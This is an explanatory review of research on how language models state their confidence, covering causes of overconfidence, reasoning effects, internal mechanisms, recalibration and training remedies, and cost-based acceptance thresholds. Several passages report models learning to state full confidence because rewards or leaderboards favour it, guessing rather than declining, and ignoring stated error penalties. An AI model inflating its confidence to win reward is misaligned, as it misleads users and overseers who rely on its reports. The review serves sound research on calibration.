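The reward can also favour high stated confidence directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) examined the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, it found that these models often favour confident responses, correct or not.

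Even a small reward bias toward high stated confidence can teach a model to always state full confidence. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, the model states confidence s, and the reward model gives 1 point for a right answer plus a bonus of 0.2 × s. The expected reward is p + 0.2s, which is highest at s = 1 for every value of p. A wrong answer is penalized no more at 95% confidence than at 55%, so nothing offsets the bonus. Without the bonus, the expected reward is p regardless of the stated confidence, so the reward provides no signal for correcting it.

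This explains well why chat models state high confidence on almost everything. It explains less well why some models are under-confident on easy questions, or why base models, which have had no such training, also misstate their confidence.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, proposes a different cause, the way developers score their models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it averages 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones, so it ranks higher on a leaderboard than if it had given no wrong answers.

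If scoring deducted 1 point for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score 64 − 36 = 28 and the cautious one would still score 60. In general, with a penalty of t / (1 − t) for each wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The Behavioral Alignment Score uses the same penalty.

A model can guess without being over-confident. Suppose it knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would guess correctly on 10% of the other 40. It would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 100% confidence in the answers it knew and 10% in its guesses. If it stated 90% for every answer, its calibration would depend on whether it guessed. It would be under-confident by 10 points if it declined the questions it didn't know, but over-confident by 26 points if it guessed, because guessing would lower its accuracy from 100% to 64%.

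The way tests are scored therefore explains why models answer when they should decline, and it fits Jackson and colleagues' finding that only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. It explains models' stated confidence only indirectly, because a test that ignores stated confidence gives developers no reason to improve it. Training the same model under both scoring rules and comparing the stated confidence that results would test the theory more directly.

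### Mixed effects of reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same underlying models, all with about 32 billion parameters. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning models' stated confidence was better on every measure. One might have expected them to be especially over-confident, because reasoning models commonly have extensive training with rewards for right answers.

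Two of the six question sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, required written answers. NonambigQA contains factual questions without ambiguous wording. Each table cell gives accuracy (%), ECE (percentage points) and AUROC (%).

| Model | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 71.8 / 12.9 / 76.9 | 51.7 / 29.7 / 72.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7 / 4.2 / 78.2 | 49.1 / 19.5 / 74.9 |
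| OR1-Preview (reasoning, also based on Qwen2.5) | 73.8 / 5.2 / 79.5 | 47.0 / 21.9 / 75.9 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4 / 8.4 / 67.5 | 64.0 / 24.6 / 64.3 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4 / 2.9 / 77.7 | 57.0 / 20.9 / 72.1 |
| EXAONE 3.5 Instruct | 71.5 / 13.0 / 74.9 | 51.1 / 30.2 / 72.1 |
| EXAONE Deep (reasoning) | 68.7 / 10.4 / 76.3 | 45.2 / 28.8 / 74.3 |

The table leaves out two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, because the paper gives identical figures for them in all sixteen columns of its main results. One set is probably a copying error, so the count of 33 is slightly uncertain.

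On NonambigQA, the four reasoning models in the table were less accurate than their counterparts but had lower ECE. Adding ECE to accuracy, as before, gives an estimated average confidence of 69% to 78% for the reasoning models and 81% to 89% for the others. The reasoning models were therefore less over-confident, but their confidence still exceeded their accuracy by about 20 to 29 points.

The researchers then tested which parts of the reasoning matter for calibration. They edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, mostly using GPT-4.1, and asked the model for its answer and confidence again. On TriviaQA, cutting the passage where the model discussed its own confidence raised ECE only from 4.2 to 6.3. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised it to 10.9. Removing the alternatives the model considered and the places where it changed course raised it to 16.1, about the same as with no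 reasoning (15.0).

The model's stated confidence thus depends heavily on the text it has just written. When an editor removes every rival answer, the remaining text resembles the reasoning for an easy question, and the model states higher confidence. Removing the hedging phrases also raised AUROC from 78% to 84%, so the model did not need those phrases to separate right answers from wrong ones, although they helped lower its confidence.

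Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of this exploratory style. For GLM-4, ECE fell from 15.0 to 2.9 on TriviaQA and from 33.8 to 12.6 on NonambigQA. The other two models improved much less. At least part of the benefit therefore comes from the reasoning itself rather than the training of reasoning models.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. Averaged over five question sets, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, the highest level raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error by 5.5% compared with the lowest. These results are milder than the paper's abstract, which says that models become even more over-confident with deeper reasoning.

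SimpleQA, the only one of the five sets with written factual answers, showed the opposite. Accuracy rose slightly with more reasoning, while ECE rose much more. Mei and colleagues also report that deeper reasoning made the models more confident in their wrong answers.

These findings are compatible because the first paper mainly compares exploratory reasoning with little or none, while Mei and colleagues compare more reasoning with less. In the first paper, forcing models to keep reasoning by adding "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration. One plausible explanation is that some exploration brings rival answers into the text, which lowers confidence when the model has several candidates. Further reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, but it can add arguments for the answer the model has already chosen.

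Reasoning also does not ensure that a model states lower confidence on harder questions. Across the five sets, Mei and colleagues found a correlation of −1 between accuracy and ECE for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, as expected if a model states similarly high confidence on every set. The correlation was weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.69). Both values are imprecise because they are based on only five sets.

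### When the stated number forms

Researchers can also trace how a model arrives at its stated confidence. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, at every token. The computation at each token can use activations from earlier tokens but not later ones.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested when a model forms its confidence. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and written trivia answers. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for confidence. Information in the model flows only from earlier text to later text, so activations at the line break can't depend on the request. If those activations already determine the confidence, the model must have computed it without being asked.

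In one experiment, the researchers took the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question and inserted them after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the second question and its answer were unchanged. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect, and changing the token just after the line break had no comparable effect.

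Another experiment blocked the final token of the prompt, where the model produces its confidence, from using particular earlier tokens. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of the responses, no more than a control did. In a shortened prompt, blocking the line break changed up to 21%. The model therefore seems to form its confidence as it finishes the answer and retrieve it later. The effect is only partial, so the information probably also reaches the final token by other routes.

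The stored confidence reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, the stated confidence predicted correctness less accurately than the average token log-probability did, with an AUROC of 71% compared with 75%.

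### Components that raise confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They tested two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on two question sets with written answers and on MMLU. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the right one and measured the change in the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. They kept the cases where this preference fell sharply and traced which components caused the difference. Most were in the middle and later layers. Within each model, many of the same components appeared for all three question sets. In the Qwen model, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections reproduced most of the effect. Removing those connections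 eliminated 75% to 79% of the preference for high numbers on the two sets with written answers.

A further test on Qwen shows that these components respond to whether an answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is true. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the right answer, "politician", with a plausible wrong answer, "priest", and with an unrelated one, "board game". Across the selected questions, the preference for high numbers fell by 8.5 units with the right answer, 7.7 with a plausible wrong answer and 8.7 with an unrelated one.

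This also helps to interpret ownership bias. The model had low confidence in the substitute answers even though they all appeared in its own message. At least in these selected cases, presenting an answer as the model's own produces high confidence only if the model would choose that answer.

### A separate signal for accuracy

A model's activations can contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tested this on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. They had each model answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict that share before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the probe's output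 and actual accuracy was 0.80.

A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Comparing ten directions for each signal instead of one gave a similar result, with the two groups about as far apart as random ones.

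Miao and Ungar conclude that the problem is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". The evidence is suggestive, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use when it states its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found confidence information at several positions where changing the activations did not change the stated confidence. The accuracy probe also reads the activations before the model answers, so it may mainly detect how hard the question is, like the simulated score that Xia and colleagues built.

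Miao and Ungar also report that the two signals conflict when one prompt asks a model both to solve a problem and to rate its confidence. They measured the difference in average activations between high and low confidence, and compared it with the difference between high and low accuracy. The cosine similarity between the two differences reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for both. They call this "reasoning contamination".

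The name is misleading because the combined prompt asked for the confidence first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. The reversal may show that the wording of a request changes how the two signals relate. It doesn't show that reasoning makes the confidence a model states afterwards less accurate, so it doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning models are better calibrated.

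Miao and Ungar found the direction that separates high from low stated confidence in each base model, then added or subtracted it in the instruction-tuned version. For Llama 3.1 8B, this moved average stated confidence from 88% down to 11% or up to 96%. The same direction still controls stated confidence after instruction tuning, so tuning seems to raise its usual level without replacing the mechanism that produces it.

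## Ways to correct stated confidence

Some remedies change only the prompt, for example by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. Others require graded answers from the model or training the model further.

### Asking for several answers

In *top-k elicitation*, a model gives its k most likely answers with a probability for each, and the most probable one counts as its answer. Wu and colleagues used k = 3 and required the probabilities to add up to 1. A model that would have given "Michio Sugeno" 95% as a single answer might instead give Sugeno 60%, Hiroshi Inose 25% and Toshiyuki Yamasaki 15%.

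The table compares this on SimpleQA with direct elicitation and with self-reflection, in which the model rates its answer in a second step. The figures are Behavioral Alignment Scores (BAS), where higher is better.

| Model | Direct | Self-reflection | Top-3 | Top-3 with self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.31 |
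| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 | −0.54 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 | −2.23 |

Top-3 elicitation did best for all five models and needed only one response. Accuracy and the area under the risk-coverage curve hardly changed, so the gain came mainly from lower confidence rather than better ranking.

Every score is still below zero, the score a user would get with no answers at all. One reason is that the three probabilities must add up to 100% even when all three answers are wrong, so the top answer always gets at least 33%. GPT-4o-mini gets only about 9% of SimpleQA right, so it must be over-confident by at least 24 points. The prompt could let the model assign some probability to "none of these", but Kadavath and colleagues found that models choose such an option too rarely.

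Other evidence on top-k elicitation is mixed. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) compared asking for up to ten answers with P(True). On SimpleQA, asking for up to ten answers gave GPT-4.1 a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than P(True) did, 34 points versus 55, but gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a higher one, 54 versus 41. In the multiple-choice tests by Xu and colleagues, top-k elicitation lowered Llama 3 70B's ECE from 51 to 32 points on expert chemistry but raised it from 2 to 9 points on high-school biology, where the model got about 90% right. The increase probably occurred because top-k elicitation lowered confidence that was already about right.

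### Rating rival answers separately

A model that lists several answers at once can use arithmetic to make their probabilities add up. Wang and Stengel-Eskin instead have it rate each answer in a separate prompt, which can reveal contradictions. In their example, a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is might give 60% confidence each to the claims that he was born in 1980 and that he was born in 1990.

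Their explanation is that merely seeing a claim raises a model's confidence in it, especially when the model knows little about the subject. To test this, they had Qwen3-8B rate its confidence in ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. Its total confidence across the ten answers, which should not exceed 100%, was typically higher on the questions it got wrong.

The remedy divides the confidence in the model's answer by this total. If f(a₀) is the confidence in the answer and f(aᵢ) the confidence in a rival answer, or *distractor*, that the model has also generated, then:

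corrected confidence = f(a₀) / max(1, f(a₀) + Σ wᵢ × f(aᵢ))

A separate language classifier sets the weights wᵢ. It gives less weight to a distractor that repeats another one or doesn't contradict the answer. Because the divisor is never below 1, this step can lower confidence but never raise it, so it can't correct under-confidence.

Suppose the imaginary model from earlier states 0.95 confidence in Michio Sugeno and 0.90 in Hiroshi Inose. Its corrected confidence in Sugeno is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51. The full method, called DINCO, averages this with the agreement among repeated answers. If that agreement is 0.70, the final confidence is 0.61.

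On SimpleQA, DINCO had an ECE of about 9 points for both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 22 and 17 for agreement alone. These results use P(True), which requires token probabilities. A version that used only the model's stated confidence, and so needs only its text, had an ECE of 16 and 8 points. It was still better calibrated than agreement alone, but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 61% and 70%, against 75% for both models).

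Without the weights, the ECE of the corrected confidence for Qwen3-8B on trivia rose from 17 to 36 points. Leaving them out makes the divisor larger and the corrected confidence lower, so the extra error must be under-confidence, caused by counting rewordings of the model's own answer as rivals.

### Asking before the answer

Xu and colleagues show a model ten questions and ask how many it could answer correctly, without asking for the answers. They then have it answer the questions in a separate prompt. They call this method Answer-Free Confidence Estimation.

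The fairest comparison is with a prompt that asks the model to answer the same ten questions and then estimate its score. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, averaged over three subjects, asking for the estimate without the answers reduced ECE from 39 to 17 points for Llama 3 70B, from 50 to 16 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 28 to 16 for GPT-4o.

On easy questions, the method can lower confidence too much. Llama 3 70B got 90% of the college biology questions right, but its ECE was 17 points with the method, compared with 1 point for ordinary stated confidence. Over-confidence can account for at most 10 of those 17 points, so at least 7 must come from under-confidence. Claude 3 Sonnet's results were similar, while GPT-4o's ECE stayed near 4. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may cause under-confidence on easier tasks.

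The paper also tests the new method with GPT-4o on the 100 SimpleQA questions mentioned earlier, where the model's ordinary stated confidence was 56 points above its accuracy. With the new method, average confidence was 25% and accuracy was 36%, so the model went from strongly over-confident to mildly under-confident. The paper reports an ECE of 6 points for this result, which can't be correct, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, which is 11 points here.

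A more basic limitation is that the model gives one estimate for ten questions. Even if "four out of ten" is accurate, the user can't tell from it which four answers to trust.

### Recalibration with graded answers

A developer can grade some of a model's answers, measure how its confidence relates to its accuracy, and use that relationship to correct later confidence scores. This leaves the model and its answers unchanged.

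*Temperature scaling* works on the raw scores, called logits, that a model gives its options before converting them to probabilities. It divides every logit gᵢ by the same number τ, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(gᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ / τ)

The developer chooses the τ that gives the lowest log loss on the graded examples. A τ above 1 lowers confidence. If a model gives one option 97% and three others 1% each, τ = 2 lowers the 97% to 77%. The ranking of the options does not change, so the model picks the same answer.

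Temperature scaling can leave a model badly over-confident on hard written questions. P(True) has only two options, "true" and "false", and no temperature can move the preferred one below 50%. If a model rates nearly all its answers as probably true but gets only 20% right, temperature scaling leaves it over-confident by about 30 points or more.

*Isotonic regression* replaces each stated confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level, adjusted where necessary so that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of three levels, and gets 10% right at 80% confidence, 30% right at 90% and 20% right at 95%. Because accuracy falls between 90% and 95%, the method pools those two levels and maps both to their combined accuracy of 25%. It maps 80% to 10%.

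Wu and colleagues fitted this correction on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and tested it on another 1,000. Llama 3.3's ECE fell from 68.1 to 1.5 points, and its BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.02. The model was then very well calibrated, but its BAS was barely better than if it had given no answers.

The reason is that Llama 3.3 gets only 19.4% of the questions right, and the correction can't change that. If the model stated 19.4% for every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, and its expected BAS would be:

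0.194 + 0.806 × ln(0.806) = 0.020

The actual score, 0.024 before rounding, is hardly higher, so the corrected confidence adds little information about which answers are right. Isotonic regression can't improve how answers are ranked by confidence, because it never moves a less confident answer above a more confident one. With the same accuracy but perfect ranking, BAS could reach almost 0.194. A model that was right 90% of the time and always stated 90% confidence would score 0.67. Nearly all of Llama's improvement comes from no longer leading users to accept wrong answers.

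The correction needs few graded answers. It reduced GPT-oss-120B's ECE from 64 points to 6 with 1,000 graded answers and to about 6 with 50, but only to 24 with ten. But these answers came from the same test as the evaluation questions.

### When the questions become easier

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer, and a developer fits a correction on hard questions, of which the model gets 20% right. The correction lowers 90% to 20%. Users then ask easy questions, and the model gets 90% of them right. The original 90% would have been exactly right, but the corrected confidence is 70 points too low. The model's BAS falls from 0.67 to 0.18 because many users now decline good answers.

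A correction fitted on an equal mix of hard and easy questions maps 90% to 55%. This is 35 points too high on the hard questions and 35 too low on the easy ones, although ECE on the mix is zero. No correction based on stated confidence alone can fix this, because the model states 90% for both kinds of question. A developer can fit a separate correction for each kind, but this requires more graded answers and a way to tell the kinds apart in advance.

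### Copying the confidence of a base model

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, correct confidence without using graded answers. They choose the temperature that brings the instruction-tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, because base models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

Setting an instruction-tuned model's temperature to match the base model's confidence across all questions makes the tuned model under-confident, because the two models sometimes choose different answers. Suppose the tuned model gives option B 95%, while the base model gives A 60% and B 20%. The base model's 60% reflects how often its own choice is right, so it is of little use for judging B. The tuned model is usually the more accurate of the two, so B's probability should be higher than 20%. But the only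 way to bring the tuned model closer to the base model here is to raise the temperature, which also lowers its confidence on every other question.

The solution is to fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. On MMLU, this reduced the ECE of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B from 23.7 to 8.6 points, slightly lower than the 9.7 from temperature scaling with a small set of graded answers. The method also worked across developers, reducing GPT-4o's ECE on medical multiple-choice questions from 21 to 7 points with Google's base Gemma 3 12B as the guide.

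For written answers, Luo and colleagues applied the method to P(True) on TruthfulQA, where it lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B from 31 to 5 points. All these results concern token probabilities, so they don't show that the method can correct a confidence number the model writes. The questions on which two models agree are probably easier than the rest, so a temperature fitted on them may leave some over-confidence on the others.

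### Training with a proper scoring rule

Training can change the confidence a model states in the first place. The training target can be a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which rewards truthful confidence.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapt the Brier score to a model that writes its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Let qᵢ be the probability that the model writes the number i, and let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loss is:

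loss = Σ qᵢ × (z − i/100)²

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer and would write "90" with probability 0.7 and "50" with probability 0.3. The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.64, and moving probability toward lower numbers reduces it. When the answer is right, moving probability toward higher numbers reduces the loss. If answers to similar questions are right 60% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model always writes "60". The model can learn this figure from answers graded only as right or wrong.

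Li and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining several facts. The table shows results before and after training, with ECE in percentage points and AUROC in percent. The last column gives the average across HotpotQA and four other datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA, ECE | TriviaQA, ECE | TruthfulQA, ECE | Five sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
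| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 → 4 | 19 → 4 | 38 → 20 | 59 → 67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63 → 42 | 43 → 35 | 48 → 35 | 62 → 69 |
| Ministral 8B | 68 → 10 | 37 → 17 | 57 → 27 | 52 → 68 |

Unlike recalibration, training also improved discrimination, though the AUROC was still a modest 67% to 69%. Qwen's ECE remained at 42 points even on the kind of question it was trained on. Training with a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee truthful confidence, even though truthful confidence gets the best score.

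The trained Llama model could also estimate how likely GPT-4o's answers were to be correct. Its estimates had an average ECE of 10 points, compared with 16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Outsiders could use this method to correct the stated confidence of a commercial model that they can't retrain.

Reinforcement learning can use the same principle. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, describe an existing method that gives an answer with stated confidence c this reward:

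reward = z − (c − z)²

If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest at c = p, where it equals p², so the model gains both from being accurate and from stating its confidence truthfully. The first z is essential because without it, a model could get the best possible reward by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

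Confidence trained this way may not carry over to other subjects. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B was well calibrated on a mathematics competition, but its ECE on written factual questions (the NQ set) was 73 points. Zhang and colleagues then trained it on ungraded NQ questions to state confidence that matched the share of its repeated answers that agreed. This lowered its ECE to 29 points.

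The training objective is provably close to the ideal one if agreement among a model's answers is close to its true chance of being right. But the guarantee is weak in the most important case, when a model repeats the same mistake every time. Agreement is then 100%, and the training teaches the model to be certain of a wrong answer.

### A preregistered failure

Training can also make stated confidence worse. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered an attempt to improve the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B, which was near the maximum for 98% of its written trivia answers. He asked the model 2,000 questions ten times each and gave each question a confidence target based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model to give its most common answer to each question, followed by that target.

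The plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. With this plan, AUROC fell from 55% to 51%, about chance, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

The filter had removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. Gemma got 48% of the questions right all ten times and 36% wrong all ten times, which left only 16% in between. After the filter, almost every target was close to 95%, so training did not push the model to write anything else.

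In an exploratory follow-up, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 77%. Training with the same targets in random order left it at 50%, so the improvement depended on matching the right target to each question. But accuracy again fell by more than 7 points, and the model almost always stated its confidence as 5% or 95%.

The model was right on 22% of the answers it gave with 5% confidence and 77% of those it gave with 95% confidence. It was under-confident by 17 points on the low-confidence half of its answers and over-confident by 18 points on the high-confidence half, but its average confidence almost exactly matched its average accuracy.

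The training method probably contributed to these extremes. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between 100 questions, of which 77 have a target of 95% and 23 have a target of 5%. A model trained to imitate the targets learns to give "95" a probability of 77%. Since the test always took the most probable token, the model would answer "95" every time. The loss in *ConfTuner* would instead favour a number near 77.

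*CALIBER* (2026) reports a similar collapse in models trained to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. The estimates made before reasoning narrowed to a few values early in training and never recovered, unless training started with those estimates.

### What trained confidence tracks

Even when training works, the model may have learned something narrower than recognising its own errors. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. They used science, medical and arithmetic questions, and tested the models on topics left out of training.

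For each question, they compared the trained confidence with two quantities. *Accuracy* was the probability that the original model gave to the right option. *Consistency* measured how concentrated its probabilities were, whether or not they were on the right option:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

M is the number of options and pⱼ is the probability of option j. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. If a model assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, its accuracy is 1% but its consistency is 0.88.

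The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards. Part of this increase may come from a change in how confidence was measured. The researchers used numbers that the models wrote for the first figure, and a probe trained together with small additions to the models' weights for the second.

The models were all trained to predict accuracy, but on the science and medical questions their confidence followed consistency more closely. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was highly confident on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its confidence followed accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency.

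Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. In arithmetic, the topic left out of training was easy multiplication, but the training included easy addition and harder multiplication. In the other sets, the models were tested on whole subjects that were new to them, such as philosophy or ophthalmology.

Two further tests support this explanation. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was in meaning from the nearest training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

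Consistency also appeared earlier in training. A probe placed halfway through the model's layers still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. The researchers conclude that a model has an internal signal of its consistency on any question, but must learn to estimate its accuracy separately for each familiar kind of question.

Consistency is still useful because a competent model is usually right when its answers agree. But consistency is misleading when a model makes the same error every time, as with the trivia mistakes that DeepSeek Flash repeated in all its extra answers. If the finding holds more widely, training on one subject will do little to expose such errors in another.

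That remains to be tested for written answers. The models in this study were small and chose from listed options without reasoning first. The poor transfer from mathematics to NQ fits the same pattern, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether confidence there followed consistency.

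## When a user or a program can rely on stated confidence

A company that uses a model to answer questions might accept answers above some level of stated confidence and send the rest to a person to review. In a hypothetical example, a program processes 1,000 questions and accepts answers with a stated confidence above 85%. The model is over-confident on the hard half of the questions and under-confident on the easy half.

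| Questions | Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Program's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hard | 90% | 200 (40%) | 300 | Accepts |
| 500 easy | 80% | 475 (95%) | 25 | Sends for review |

The program accepts 300 wrong answers and sends 475 right ones for review. If it instead accepted answers with a stated confidence of 80% and reviewed those at 90%, it would accept only 25 wrong answers and send 200 right ones for review.

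The example is extreme because higher confidence goes with lower accuracy. But something similar happened in the small test by Xu and colleagues, where GPT-4o stated higher confidence on SimpleQA than on the much easier NQ-open.

### How costs set the threshold

Suppose that each review costs R and always corrects a wrong answer, and that each wrong answer the program accepts costs E. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p) × E on average. Accepting is cheaper than reviewing when this is less than R, which means:

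p > 1 − R / E

The Behavioral Alignment Score uses the same reasoning, with the threshold t equal to 1 − R/E. If a review (R) costs $3 and an error (E) costs $20, the threshold is 1 − 3/20 = 85%. It rises to 99% if an error costs $300 and falls to 50% if an error costs $6.

An 85% threshold is therefore right for the program above, where a review costs $3 and an error costs $20. The next table compares the total cost of using this threshold with the total costs of three other policies.

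| Policy | Errors | Reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept answers with stated confidence above 85% | $6,000 | $1,500 | $7,500 |
| Accept everything | $6,500 | $0 | $6,500 |
| Review everything | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Accept the easy answers, review the hard ones | $500 | $1,500 | $2,000 |

The program's policy is the most expensive of the four, although its threshold is correct. If the model's stated confidence had been 40% on the hard questions and 95% on the easy ones, the same threshold would have produced the cheapest policy.

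Over-confidence and under-confidence both add to the loss. Accepting a hard answer costs $12 on average, $9 more than reviewing it. Under-confidence wastes $2 per easy question, because reviewing the answer costs $3 and accepting it would cost $1 on average.

Under-confidence costs less here partly because half the questions are hard. If 900 of the 1,000 questions were easy, under-confidence would waste $1,800, compared with $900 for over-confidence. Losses from under-confidence are also easier to overlook, because a needless review looks like careful work, while an accepted wrong answer may lead to a complaint.

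### Testing a threshold

The formula requires the true probability that an answer is right, but the program has only the model's stated confidence. A developer therefore has to grade some answers and measure the accuracy of those with stated confidence above the threshold.

Recalibrating on the whole mix would not fix the program above. Isotonic regression would assign both groups a confidence of 67.5%, so the program would review everything unless the developer could separate easy questions from hard ones in advance, perhaps by topic.

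The test questions also have to resemble those the program will handle. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA Diamond and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a much harder set in which many questions need written answers. The model's average stated confidence fell only from 94% on GPQA to 89% on HLE, while its ECE rose from 6 points to 51. Subtracting ECE from confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 88% on GPQA and 38% on HLE. A developer who tested the model only on GPQA would have had little warning of how often its confident answers on HLE were wrong.

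Because stated confidence depends on the prompt, the test should use the same model and prompt as the final program. It also needs enough answers to estimate accuracy precisely. If 190 of 200 accepted answers are right, the long-run accuracy is probably between 91% and 97%, which may be too wide a range when errors are serious.

### Whether models act on their own confidence

A developer could instead tell the model the penalty for an error and let it decide when to decline. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this on ten models, including GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They told each model that a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and declining scored 0. A model with accurate confidence should answer only when that confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1, 91% for λ = 10 and 99% for λ = 100.

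As the penalty rose to 100, the models' stated confidence hardly changed, and they kept answering almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

The researchers also calculated how each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. The table shows average scores for five of the models on HLE, across penalties of 10 or more. The scores are average points divided by 1 + λ, which keeps them between −1 and 1.

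| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, program applies threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

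When a program outside the model applied the threshold, all ten models scored higher, but none scored above 0, the score for declining every question. GPT-5 nano came closest, at −0.004. Its confidence averaged 51% and the thresholds were at least 91%, so the program probably rejected nearly all its answers. Its score improved mostly because it gave fewer answers, so the improvement is weak evidence that its confidence could pick out the right ones.

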